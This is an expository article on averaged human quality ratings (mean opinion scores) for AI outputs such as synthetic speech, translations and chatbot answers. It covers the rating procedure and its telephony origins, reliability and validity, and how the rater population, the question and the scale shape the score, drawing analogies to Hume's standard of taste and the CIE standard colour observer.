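# Measuring the quality of AI outputs by averaging human ratings

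## What an averaged quality score is and how one is made

An averaged quality score is the arithmetic mean of the ratings that several people give to the same AI output, such as a chatbot answer, a summary, a translated passage or a clip of synthetic speech. Researchers use these scores to compare systems or to check that a change hasn't made a system worse. The best-known version is the mean opinion score (MOS), which comes from telephony and usually runs from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

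People do the rating because no instrument can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness or naturalness. An answer is helpful to a particular person, so a rating depends on who gives it as well as on what they rate. This is called observer-dependence. Averaging combines many of these ratings into one number that fits in a table, and the main question about the method is whether a reader can still tell whose judgements that number reflects.

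### The procedure

Researchers first choose which outputs to test. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), a listening test of machine speech in several English accents, used 4,000 samples, made up of human recordings and the output of 24 systems. Nine of the systems resynthesise recorded speech and 15 read text aloud.

The next step is to recruit a panel, the raters who take part. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Listening Experiment Archive*, a US government laboratory's guide to its own tests, gives 20 to 100 people as the usual number for telephone equipment, in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. The panel stands in for a target population, the people whose judgement the score should represent. *CodecMOS-Accent* had 25 listeners from a crowdsourcing company: 19 American, three English, two Canadian and one Scottish. No later step in the arithmetic can show whether that group represents English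 listeners at large.

Each rater then answers a fixed question that names the construct, meaning the property being rated. Two papers that both report a "mean opinion score" asked about different properties. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a protocol for synthetic speech in Pashto, has listeners rate how much a clip sounds like natural speech from a native speaker, "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations", so a clip that gets the words wrong can still earn the top score. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the technical report on a model that handles speech as well as text, annotators judged fluency and pronunciation clarity, so mispronunciation affected the score.

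Raters choose from a fixed scale. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* described each step: 1 (bad) for nearly unintelligible audio, 3 (fair) for audio that is noticeably awkward but can be followed without major trouble, and 5 (excellent) for a voice nearly indistinguishable from a human one. Its annotators heard five systems in shuffled order without knowing which was which. *PashtoTTS-Bench* also hides the systems behind neutral file names, and it repeats some clips to check whether listeners rate them the same both times.

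Then comes the averaging, first over raters and afterwards over outputs. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rating that rater $j$ gives to output $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of people who rated that output, and let $m$ be the number of outputs from one system. The score of the output and the score of the system are

$$M_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} r_{ij}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} M_i .$$

The order of averaging matters when some outputs have more raters than others. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, each listener rated 784 samples, for a total of 19,600 sets of ratings. That is an average of 4.9 per sample, so some samples had fewer raters than others. Averaging within each sample first gives every sample equal weight, whereas a single mean over all the ratings would give more weight to samples with more raters.

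Finally, the testers report the mean with an interval. *TTS-Guard* (2026), which tests a way of proving who owns a text-to-speech model, checked whether its method spoils the sound. It dropped the highest and lowest rating for each clip, averaged the rest, and then averaged over 30 utterances. One of the models, YourTTS, scored 3.71 (95% interval 3.62 to 3.80) before the treatment and 3.66 (3.57 to 3.75) after it. The difference was not statistically significant.

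*TTS-Guard* computed these intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new panel at random from the actual listeners, allowing repeats, then recomputes the mean, and does this 10,000 times. The spread of these means shows how much the score might have changed with other listeners of the same sort, but not with listeners of a different sort, because none were in the pool.

### From telephone lines to chatbots

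According to *A Revised Telephone Transmission Rating Plan* (1955), an account of practice in the American Bell System, telephone engineers before about 1930 rated circuits by how much they reduced loudness. The engineers knew that noise, distortion and sidetone (the speaker's own voice in the earpiece) also made calls worse, but they had no way to combine all these effects into "a single figure of merit". Asking people to rate the whole call can provide such a figure, because each listener judges all the effects together.

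The British Post Office planned its telephone network so that a certain percentage of connections would give customers a defined degree of satisfaction. Richards (1974), in *Calculation of opinion scores for telephone connections*, complained that the laboratory tests behind this planning were expensive and slow, and "rather imprecise" unless they were very large.

The method that became standard was already in the literature by then. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, surveyed speech tests in the mid-1980s and cited a 1967 report by Rothauser and Urbanek for the "category judgment" method, in which listeners sort speech signals into five classes from excellent to unsatisfactory. Before the test, the experimenters played one or two reference signals and told the listeners the "correct" category for each. The survey describes the mean opinion score in much the same terms.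 The listener picks a word, such as "good", which the analyst records as a 4.

The international standards committee at first recommended conversation tests, which assess a line in real use. It allowed listening tests, in which people judge recorded clips, only as a supplement and under certain conditions. At Bell Laboratories, staff volunteers let a system called Sybil degrade a small share of their ordinary internal calls, and after an altered call they dialled a digit to give their opinion. Listening tests are easier to organise, and by the 1980s engineers used them widely to assess codecs, the devices that compress speech.

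The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, described the procedure in *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality* (1993). An annex covers absolute category rating, in which listeners judge each sample on its own against a fixed scale. ITU's August 1996 revision, numbered P.800, is still in force. A later ITU standard, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021, first issued in 2018), covers tests that participants take online, using their own devices at home or elsewhere. ITU regards these tests as a complement to laboratory work.

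Researchers in speech synthesis adopted the method almost unchanged, replacing the telephone circuit with a machine voice and often replacing "quality" with "naturalness". Machine translation developed its own variants. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) uses WMT's human "direct assessment" scores from 2017 to 2024, for which annotators rated the quality of each translation directly. In 2025 the organisers had professional annotators mark the errors in a translation as well as score it (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). For two language pairs, they instead calculated the score from a weighted count of major and minor errors.

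When language models arrived, the same evaluators extended quality ratings, once used for telephone lines, to almost any kind of text. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion contest that tested models on five kinds of problem in 30 languages, including open-ended writing and summaries of texts in another language.

Two recent studies of chatbots give examples of these scores. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice for people whose abusers use phones, accounts and other technology against them. Participants said how confident they felt about following each answer, and the replies "very", "somewhat", "slightly" and "not at all" were scored 3, 2, 1 and 0. A chatbot called Aimee had the highest mean, 2.35, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical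 distance of a rating from the mean) of 0.79. Another, Ruth, had the lowest, 1.98 after statistical adjustment. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports average human ratings of helpfulness between 3.87 and 3.97, over about 8,900 rated pairs, with a standard deviation near 1.0. The studies used different questions and scales, so the higher averages in the second don't show that its answers were better than Aimee's.

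Good systems can also have average scores too close to tell apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight translation systems on part of the WMT material. The contest's own quality scores divided them into only two statistically distinct groups, with seven systems in one group. Other protocols produced different rankings.

### Reliability and validity

An averaged score's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how similar the score would be if someone repeated the measurement. Validity is how strongly the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct, such as naturalness or helpfulness.

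Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a tutorial for people who work with human-labelled data, uses a bathroom scale to explain the difference between reliability and validity. The scale is reliable if it shows the same weight every time. If its readings vary, the owner can improve reliability by stepping on it several times and taking the average. But suppose the owner believes that the scale measures height. Height and weight are somewhat correlated, so the readings will not look absurd, and averaging will make them steadier, but they will still be readings of weight.

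The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a thousand people with no medical knowledge rate medical answers for correctness, and all of them go by how fluent and assured the answers sound. A second thousand such raters would produce nearly the same mean, so the score would be highly reliable even though it measured fluency instead of correctness.

Published studies often report how closely raters agree, which is evidence of reliability but not of validity. *TTS-Guard* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and *PashtoTTS-Bench* says that testers should label their results unreliable if alpha falls below 0.5. Validity needs a separate argument. In *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people who had taken a test received feedback from a human expert and from ChatGPT, without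 being told which was which, and rated both from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness and usefulness. The study treats the gap between the two averages as a sign of how "human-like" the machine's feedback seemed, although the raters were not asked about that. Feedback could be more useful than a person's and still read like a machine's, so using these ratings to measure human-likeness requires evidence that the two are related.

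Such evidence can come from comparing a score with a better-established one. *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* (2020) treats reliability and validity separately for crowdsourced speech ratings, and judges validity by comparison with laboratory scores. This is reasonable if the laboratory scores are themselves valid. Otherwise, agreement shows only that the two panels responded to the same thing, which may not be quality.

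### Three readings of the mean

Readers can take an averaged score in three ways, and the table of results looks the same under each.

One way to read an averaged quality score is as an index, a number defined by convention. On this reading, a mean opinion score (MOS) is whatever the prescribed procedure yields, and it is wrong only if someone departs from the procedure. Regulators can use such a score as a pass mark, which requires fixed rules but no theory of what quality is. Viasat's *Response to Commission Staff Second Request for Information* (2019) describes how the satellite internet company's employees telephoned subscribers in July 2018 and ran the ITU's conversation test, and it reports that the mean exceeded the number that the US Federal Communications Commission requires. Conventions can change, however, and in 2009 the ITU withdrew a standard with a four-point scale because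 five-point scales had replaced it. Because "MOS" covers several procedures, the ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016) also provides labels that show whether a score refers to listening, talking or conversation, and whether it comes from people or from a model that predicts their ratings.

A more ambitious reading treats the mean as an estimate of a true quality that the output has. *ComPASS* (2026), a study of chatbots that offer companionship and support, had three annotators score 100 samples and used their mean as "the human reference" for checking a language model's scores. The correlation was 0.66. To use the mean as a reference is to treat it, for practical purposes, as the right answer. The tutorial from Unofficial Google Data Science sets out a statistical model that would justify this. In slightly simplified notation,

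$$r_{ij} = \mu + q_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the general average, $q_i$ is the output's own value, $b_j$ is the habitual generosity or strictness of the rater, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. If the habits and the noise centre on zero, they shrink as the panel grows, and the mean approaches $\mu + q_i$. The weight rests on $q_i$, which has no subscript for the rater: the model assumes that each output has one value, the same for everybody. The tutorial itself concedes that some questions, such as how funny a joke is, have no objective answer.

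On the last and most modest reading, the mean summarises the panel's opinions, as a poll does, and no rater is mistaken. NTIA's survey comes close to this when it describes subjective testing as a way of measuring "user acceptance or preference" by drawing on potential users. Two panels can have different means without contradicting each other, because each mean describes different people's opinions. The score still needs a named target population, because a summary of opinions means little unless the reader knows whose they are.

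The choice of reading can make a practical difference. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026), 15 native speakers of Japanese rated 656 speech samples for naturalness on a five-point scale. Natural speech averaged 3.49 ± 0.09, and heavily clipped speech averaged 1.12. As an index, 3.49 is the result of this test and can be compared with the 1.12 from the same test. As an estimate of true naturalness, it is puzzling because it puts natural speech only halfway between 3 and 4. As a summary of opinions, it isn't puzzling, because it records how 15 people used a five-point scale after hearing every sample in mixed order.

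### Two explanations and ten raters

In an invented example with the same structure as these tests, five novices and five experts read two explanations of the same subject, A and B, and rate each from 1 to 5.

| | Each of the five novices | Each of the five experts | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Explanation B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

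## How averaging turns many observers' judgements into one fixed property

Averaged over all ten raters, explanation A scores 3.5, half a point more than B, although every expert on the panel preferred B. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader would be wrong to treat 3.5 as a property of A in the way that its word count is. A rating depends on both the output and the rater, so it is a function with two inputs, $q(\text{output}, \text{rater})$. Here $q(A, \text{novice}) = 5$ and $q(A, \text{expert}) = 2$. A table of results lists A with one number and no rater, and readers can't interpret that number without knowing whose ratings were used and how they were combined.

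### Two-place and one-place words

Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this kind of mistake in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008). His example is an artist who drew a magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. The artist assumes that the monster must find her attractive because she *is* attractive. Attractiveness is a two-place function, which needs both an admirer and the woman as inputs, but the artist treats it as a one-place function, which needs only the woman. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a building is on the left or the right side of the road without saying which way the traveller is going.

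He accepts another description of the same facts as equally valid. Suppose we name Fred's way of judging "Fred::Sexiness" and define it in terms of skin texture, clothing and so on. This function needs only the woman as input, and all onlookers can agree that she has 5 units of it. The definition doesn't have to mention Fred. It is a separate, empirical fact that Fred judges people this way. The monster uses a different function, on which the same woman scores 0.01, so the two scores don't conflict.

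Programmers call the step between these descriptions currying. If a program gives the function "plus" only one of its two numbers, say 2, it gets back a function that adds 2 to any number. Similarly, giving $q$ a rater produces that rater's own scoring function, which needs only an output. "A is more helpful than B" is true on a novice's function and false on an expert's, so the sentence is incomplete until someone says which function they mean.

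A quality score can legitimately be a function of the output alone, with values everyone accepts, as long as someone has specified whose ratings were averaged to produce it.

### One person, an ideal judge or an average

The simplest approach is to use one person's ratings. The scores then reflect a real person's opinion, and anyone can ask that person about the reasons behind them. But the result depends on who is chosen, since any of the experts would rate B higher and any of the novices would rate A higher. People with different preferences have no reason to care about the result unless they have a reason to defer to the chosen rater.

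David Hume tries to supply such a reason in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He begins with the sceptical view that a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about the same object and all be right, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. He replies that nobody believes this in extreme cases. Anyone who ranked the minor poet Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

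Hume solves this by idealising the observer. A "true judge" has good sense and a delicate taste, has practised, has compared many works and is free of prejudice. The standard of taste is "the joint verdict of such, wherever they are to be found". He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong, which shows that both men were right even though their reports differed.

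In an AI output, the equivalent of the key might be a factual error. If explanation A contains a mistake that only experts can notice, their 2s are like the taste of iron, and the novices' 5s show only that the novices missed it. But the experts might have given A the same 2s because it was too elementary for them, and the ratings alone can't distinguish the two cases. Hume argues that a critic must take up the position of the work's intended audience, and that a work is better or worse according to how well it serves its purpose. So if A was written for beginners, an expert who marks it down for being elementary is judging badly.

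Hume admits that true judges are hard to find. He calls the questions of where they are and how to recognise them "embarrassing", but insists that they are questions of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. He also allows that some disagreement will remain among good judges, with neither side at fault. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume says that people look in vain for a standard to settle such differences.

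Averaging avoids the search for a judge. Let $P$ be a population of raters and let $r$ be a rater drawn at random from it. The population's score for an output is

$$Q_P(\text{output}) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,q(\text{output}, r)\,], \qquad r \sim P,$$

which is simply the mean rating that the output would get if everyone in $P$ rated it. The panel's average is an estimate of this quantity, and how good an estimate depends on how the testers drew the panel from $P$.

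Unlike Hume's procedure, the mean always produces a number. It gives 3.5 for A whether the experts have noticed an error, have misjudged the audience or want something different from an explanation. Testers can combine the two approaches by restricting $P$ to qualified people and averaging their ratings, much as WMT's organisers did with professional annotators in 2025. This still leaves open what to do when qualified people disagree.

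### What kind of fact the mean is

$Q_P$ can reasonably be called objective. Take a population that is half novices and half experts. A novice who loves explanation A and an expert who dislikes it can both accept that its score in that population is 3.5. If they doubt it, they can check by drawing new raters from the same population and asking them the same question. Their own opinions of A don't affect the answer. In this respect the score resembles Fred::Sexiness, except that the fixed judge is a population instead of Fred.

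The novice and the expert agree on a fact about A and $P$ together, which is compatible with any opinion about A itself. The novice still thinks that A deserves a 5, and the expert still thinks that it deserves a 2. Everyone can therefore accept that A scores 3.5 without accepting that A is fairly good.

The score also doesn't have to match any rater's view. No one in the example gave A a 3.5, and no one could have on a five-point scale. Rounding doesn't help, because no one gave it a 3 or a 4 either. The same can happen with a panel of specialists, such as psychiatrists. Using a single observer would avoid this problem, since the score would at least be that person's judgement.

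Yudkowsky imagines Fred's function spelled out in terms of the woman's features, so that anyone could apply it without consulting Fred. Testers rarely have such a description of $Q_P$. They know its values for the outputs that people have rated, but they usually have to collect more ratings from the population to learn its value for a new output.

### How the make-up of the population moves the score

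In the running example, let $p$ be the share of novices in the population. Novices give A a 5 and experts give it a 2, so

$$Q_P(A) = 5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p,$$

while B scores 3 whatever the mixture, because both groups give it a 3.

| Share of novices | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |
| 20% | 2.6 | 3.0 | B |
| One third | 3.0 | 3.0 | Tie |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.0 | A |
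| 80% | 4.4 | 3.0 | A |
| 100% | 5.0 | 3.0 | A |

Explanation A's average rating is 1.8 points higher when 80% of the raters are novices than when 20% are, even though the explanation and each rater's judgement stay the same. A's average is lower than B's when fewer than one third of the raters are novices.

The same reasoning works for any groups. Suppose group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the population and prefers A to B by $d_k$ points on average, with a negative number if it prefers B. Then

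$$Q_P(A) - Q_P(B) = \sum_k p_k\, d_k .$$

Changing the mix of groups in a population can reverse the order of two outputs' average ratings if, and only if, the groups disagree about which one they prefer. In the example, the novices prefer A by 2 points and the experts prefer B by 1, so the order changes when novices make up one third of the population, where $2p = 1 - p$. To find out whether a ranking could change in this way, researchers have to look at each group's ratings separately.

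B's rating depends on who gives it, even though its score is 3 in every population that contains only these two groups and so looks like a property of B alone. The two groups happen to agree, but a group that the testers never recruited, such as children or people reading in a second language, might rate B differently. A steady score across several panels shows that those panels agree, which isn't enough to show that the rater doesn't matter.

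In real panels, too, each group of listeners supplies some share of the ratings, even when nobody chose the shares. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, the listening test of accented English, Americans supplied 76% of the ratings. If they heard a Scottish voice differently from the one Scottish listener, its average ratings would mostly reflect how it sounds to Americans.

### The standard observer of colour

Hume compares taste to colour. Philosophers of his time commonly held that colour exists only in the mind, yet people still call the way an object looks to a healthy eye in daylight its true colour. About 170 years later, colour scientists used averaging to turn a version of this idea into an international standard.

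The measurements came from two laboratories in and near London in the late 1920s. W. D. Wright at Imperial College tested ten observers with normal colour vision, and J. Guild at the National Physical Laboratory tested seven. Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard* reconstructs what they did. Wright's observers looked at a small square divided into two halves. One half showed light of a single wavelength, and the other showed a mixture of red, green and blue light. The amount of each colour in the mixture could be varied until the halves looked the same, and the three matching amounts were the result for that wavelength. Guild used a similar instrument with different red, green and blue lights.

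Wright and Guild each converted their results to the same three standard lights. When Wright published his converted table, Guild saw that it was almost identical to his own and averaged the two. If the two laboratories' tables counted equally, each of Guild's seven observers had a weight of 1/14 in the result and each of Wright's ten had 1/20, so the "average observer" depended on a choice about how to average. Guild also smoothed the figures by drawing the best curve through the points on a large chart and moving stray interpolated points onto it. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French initials) adopted a further adjusted version as its "standard colorimetric observer".

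The standard observer is a set of three curves. For each wavelength $\lambda$ they give the amounts of red, green and blue light that the averaged observer needs for a match, written $\bar r(\lambda)$, $\bar g(\lambda)$ and $\bar b(\lambda)$. For a light with power $E(\lambda)$ at each wavelength, an instrument computes

$$R = \int E(\lambda)\,\bar r(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \quad G = \int E(\lambda)\,\bar g(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \quad B = \int E(\lambda)\,\bar b(\lambda)\,d\lambda .$$

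Two lights with the same three numbers match for the standard observer, even if their wavelengths are quite different, and no one has to look at them to check. This is the one-place function that Yudkowsky describes, fully specified and usable without the 17 people it came from.

The CIE standard works as a fixed scale because everyone uses the same published curves. Broadbent reports that one of Wright's figures contained a numerical error, that nobody published the smoothed table from which the CIE derived its values, and that he had to work backwards from the finished standard to recover it. He suspects the work was rushed before the 1931 meeting. These problems don't make a paint manufacturer's measurement wrong, because the manufacturer and the customer both use the adopted curves as an index.

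The average observer is a less reliable description of individual people. Wright's observers agreed closely on the single-wavelength lights but not on white. For the same standard white light, the red share of the matching mixture ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 and the green share from 0.32 to 0.54, mainly because people have different amounts of yellow pigment at the centre of the retina. Wright used averages of 0.243 and 0.410, but Broadbent considers their precision questionable. In Munsell Color's *Three Concepts of Color*, the philosopher C. L. Hardin cites the colour scientist Ralph Evans's rough estimate that a perfect match for the average observer would probably dissatisfy about 90% of real observers, because people's eyes differ by much more than the smallest colour difference they can see.

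The standard's full name is a reminder of this, because it contains the word "observer" and a date. Users also specify the field of view, two degrees, because colour matches change with the size of the patch. The CIE later added a separate ten-degree observer for larger patches. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, describe a more recent CIE proposal for curves tied more closely to the physiology of the eye. People who follow these conventions report which observer a colour measurement is for.

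### Whose green is the real green?

The standard observer determines whether two lights match but not what colour they are, and philosophers disagree about whether an average could settle that. Their favourite example is unique green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. *Locating the Unique Hues* (Allen, 2010) describes an experiment by Schefrin and Werner in which people with normal colour vision placed it anywhere from 488 to 536 nanometres, about 16% of the visible spectrum. Each person's own choices vary much less, generally staying within 10 nanometres, and for some people within 2. Across people, the range for unique green overlapped the range for unique blue, so a light that was pure green to one person could be pure blue to another.

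One proposal is to treat the mean of the observers' judgements as the true wavelength of unique green. In that experiment the mean was 509 nanometres, and Allen points out that about 90% of the normal observers would then be wrong. The choice also looks ad hoc, since it is unclear why the people who happen to be near the mean should be the ones who see correctly.

Hardin takes the variation as evidence that nothing outside the mind is really coloured. He thinks only a convention could determine which sample is unique green. People might agree to use the sample that most observers choose, but they could also agree on a different one. In *Three Concepts of Color* he writes that the average observer is "a statistical concept" and that the question of who sees colours as they really are may have no meaningful answer.

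Jonathan Cohen argues in *Perceptual Variation, Realism, and Relativization* that any preference for one normal observer over another is often arbitrary, and that colours should be understood as relative to perceivers. A light can be unique green (neither bluish nor yellowish) for one person and bluish green for another, and both can be right. In *Color Relationalism*, Cohen compares being coloured with being humorous, which plausibly also depends on a relation to something outside the thing. On this view, a standard observer is one perceiver among many, and true statements about what matches for that observer don't make other perceivers wrong.

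Alex Byrne and David Hilbert think that colours are physical properties of objects, roughly ways of reflecting light. Normal observers who disagree about a precise shade can't all be right, and there may be a fact about which light is unique green that nobody can discover. They compare this to a murder case, where the lack of a clear culprit doesn't show that there was no murder. They think that what most normal people see is evidence of an object's colour but doesn't make the object that colour. In a later paper, *Color Relationalism and Relativism* (2017), they argue directly against Cohen's theory.

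A variation on their position relies on something like Hume's true judge. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin (2007), in *The Truth about “The Truth about True Blue”*, discuss a case from the philosopher Michael Tye. A surface looks pure blue to John and slightly greenish to Jane, and both pass the usual tests of colour vision. One of Tye's solutions is that at least one of them isn't a "Normal" observer, even though both are normal in the ordinary sense of passing the tests. This preserves a single true colour but still requires an account of what makes an observer Normal.

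The size of the disagreement matters to all these arguments, and Allen, who defends mind-independent colours, thinks it is easy to exaggerate. People are poor at distinguishing wavelengths in part of the green region, so wavelengths many nanometres apart can look only modestly different. He cites work by Wuerger and colleagues, who used a scale that allows for this and found that judgements varied only about 1.5 times as much between people as within one person. Judgements also vary less for unique yellow, and two people who disagree about its exact position will still agree that both choices are yellowish.

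These positions correspond fairly well to the three readings of an averaged score. Hardin's convention matches the index, Byrne and Hilbert's unknown fact matches the true quality that a mean might estimate, and Cohen's relative colours match the summary of opinions. All three positions are compatible with using the CIE standard, and none requires the mean to be the true colour.

### How far the comparison with quality goes

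An averaged quality score resembles the standard observer used in colour measurement. Each replaces responses that vary from person to person with an average. That average can be useful to people even if they never agree on what colour or quality ultimately is, but it can fit a particular person badly.

But colour has three advantages over quality. The most important is that colour matches add up. If two lights look the same, adding an identical third light to each leaves them looking the same, at least approximately. Because of this regularity, which Hermann Grassmann described in 1853, matches at a few dozen wavelengths are enough to predict the match for any light. No comparable rule exists for an explanation or a summary. The rating of an answer isn't the sum of the ratings of its sentences, since one dangerous error can ruin an otherwise excellent reply. Ratings of a thousand old answers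 therefore don't determine the rating of a new one.

Colour matching is also a simpler task for the observer than rating. The observer reports only whether two halves of a field look the same, and the experimenter records physical amounts of light. A rater must decide how good something is and then express that as a number or a word, which adds another source of difference between people.

Finally, raters of AI outputs differ for more reasons than observers of colour do. Much of the difference between normal observers comes from measurable features of the eye, such as the yellow pigment that spread out Wright's results for white. Raters also differ in what they know, need and value. Some of those differences are errors that better information would remove, as when a novice overlooks a false statement. Others are matters of taste, like preferring Horace to Ovid. "People with normal colour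 vision" is a reasonable, if imperfect, population for most uses of colour, but there is no obvious population for rating explanations, because an explanation for schoolchildren needs different raters from one for surgeons.

Because of this last difference, naming the population matters more for quality than for colour. A colour measurement that doesn't name its observer is often still usable, because most industries use the same few standard observers, whereas a quality score that doesn't name its population could reflect almost anyone's judgements.

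### What has to stay attached to the number

The conditions of the rating must be stated along with the population, because the same people can give different ratings under different conditions. Colour scientists specify the field of view for this reason. Hume similarly says that an experiment in taste needs a proper time and place, a calm mind and attention to the object. For an AI output, the conditions include the question, the scale, the surroundings and the other outputs in the test. If $C$ stands for these conditions, the full symbol is $Q_{P,C}(A)$. A score published only as "3.5" leaves out both the population $P$ and the conditions $C$.

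The term "mean opinion score" at least indicates that the number comes from opinions, and the ITU's labels add some of the test conditions. The listeners still need to be described separately. In the Japanese listening test, the score of 3.49 for natural speech is easy to interpret alongside a description of who listened and what else they heard, but under a column heading such as "naturalness" it looks like a fact about human speech.

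Even with a label, readers can carry a score to a new setting in two ways. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Twin Earth has water if "water" means whatever the local liquid is, but not if it means H₂O. The meaning of "quality" can shift in the same way. Suppose explanation A scores 4.4 in a town where 80% of people are novices, and someone then publishes it in a town where 80% are experts. If "quality" means the mean rating of the local people, A's quality drops to 2.6. If it means the mean rating in the first town, A's quality is still 4.4 in the second, even though most people there would give it a 2. Either meaning is acceptable, but a reader who takes the 4.4 from the first town as the local rating in the second will wrongly expect the experts to like A.

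The scores 4.4 and 2.6 are both correct and don't conflict when each is reported with the population that gave it. Without the populations, they look like two inaccurate measurements of the same thing, and a careful analyst might well average them to get 3.5, which isn't the score in either town.

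## How the question and the rating scale shape the score

The two towns gave explanation A different scores because different people lived in them. One group of people can also give A two different scores if the testers change the question. Suppose the testers first ask the five novices and five experts how easy A is to follow, and all ten give it a 5. Then they ask how accurate it is. The experts, who have spotted a mistake, give it a 2, while the novices give it another 5, so the score falls from 5.0 to 3.5.

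Before rating begins, testers decide which property to name, how to word the question, how many answer options to offer, how to label them, and whether raters see outputs one at a time or side by side. These choices are all part of the conditions $C$ in $Q_{P,C}(A)$.

### What raters are asked to judge

Even a simple question can need clarifying. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from earlier research on crowd work: "Is there a dog in this image?" A worker might reasonably ask whether the dog has to be a real animal, whether half a dog is enough, or whether a wolf counts.

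"Naturalness" is much more open to interpretation than "dog", and researchers define it differently. *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-speech systems, tells listeners that naturalness includes whether they feel a real person is speaking. *SpeechSplice* (2026), which tests a way of controlling how a synthetic voice pronounces words, asks listeners to rate naturalness and acoustic quality with a single score and tells them in a highlighted warning not to judge pronunciation. *PashtoTTS-Bench* also excludes pronunciation, but its question doesn't mention acoustic quality.

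If a convincingly human voice mispronounces one word over a faint hiss, a listener following the *PashtoTTS-Bench* instructions could still give the clip a 5. Under the *SpeechSplice* instructions, the hiss should lower the rating but the mispronunciation shouldn't. The annotators for *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, who judged pronunciation clarity, would have lowered their rating for the mispronounced word. In the *TTSDS2* test, the rating would depend on whether the mispronunciation made the speaker seem more like a machine or a person.

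Citing the telephone standard, P.800, doesn't establish what listeners were asked either. According to FORCE Technology, a company that offers listening tests, the standard's method for rating one clip at a time allows questions about three things: the quality of the speech, the effort needed to understand it, and whether the listener likes the loudness. Naturalness isn't among them, so speech researchers write their own question even when they otherwise follow the standard. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) names its instructions as the main departure from P.800. It asked, "How natural does the speech sample sound?", and treated the answer as a combined measure of signal quality, noise and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). The question gives no weights for the three, so each listener decides how much each one counts.

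What listeners hear before a clip can also change the property they rate. In *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2019), listeners rated naturalness when a clip stood alone and appropriateness when it followed some context, since a sentence can sound natural by itself and still be wrong as a continuation. In *Practical & Contextual Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, Pine, Lothian and colleagues (2025) object that the usual naturalness test removes context, so its results don't help researchers evaluate a system for a particular use.

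Instructions can affect ratings even when they don't describe the property being rated. *TTSDS2* warned listeners that they wouldn't be paid if they rated too many attention checks "unreasonably". The warning discourages careless clicking, but it might also discourage listeners from reporting sincere but unusual opinions.

### Naturalness or quality

*Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed how speech-synthesis papers from two conferences in 2021 and 2022 reported these choices. Most authors didn't report the labels on the scale, the size of the steps between allowed answers, or the instructions to listeners. Those who did report them had set up their tests in different ways. Readers often couldn't tell whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality.

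Asking about "quality" rather than "naturalness" can change the score for the same clip. A synthetic voice can be clean and clear but obviously artificial, so listeners would rate it higher for quality than for naturalness. They would do the reverse for a person speaking on a bad telephone line. The choice of word should matter much less for a voice that is good or bad in both respects.

An uneven effect like this would be hard to correct, because no single correction works if asking about quality adds half a point to one system's score and almost nothing to another's. If it always added half a point, a reader could subtract that and compare the result with a naturalness score.

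### Steps, labels and descriptions

*Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* allowed half points because they gave slightly finer distinctions among the best clips. Half points increase the number of possible answers on a five-point scale from five to nine, but they don't necessarily change the mean. Suppose ten listeners would all give a clip 2.5 but can use only whole points. If five choose 2 and five choose 3, the mean is still 2.5. If all ten choose 2, the mean drops to 2.0. Half points would therefore raise the score from a panel that tends to round down, although having nine answers might also change how people rate in other ways.

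The labels also vary. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* lists its labels as "poor", "bad", "fair", "good" and "excellent", whereas the usual telephone scale puts "bad" at the bottom and "poor" above it. A listener who thinks a clip is "bad" would give it a 2 on the first scale and a 1 on the second. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) lists label changes among the acceptable changes to the test methods.

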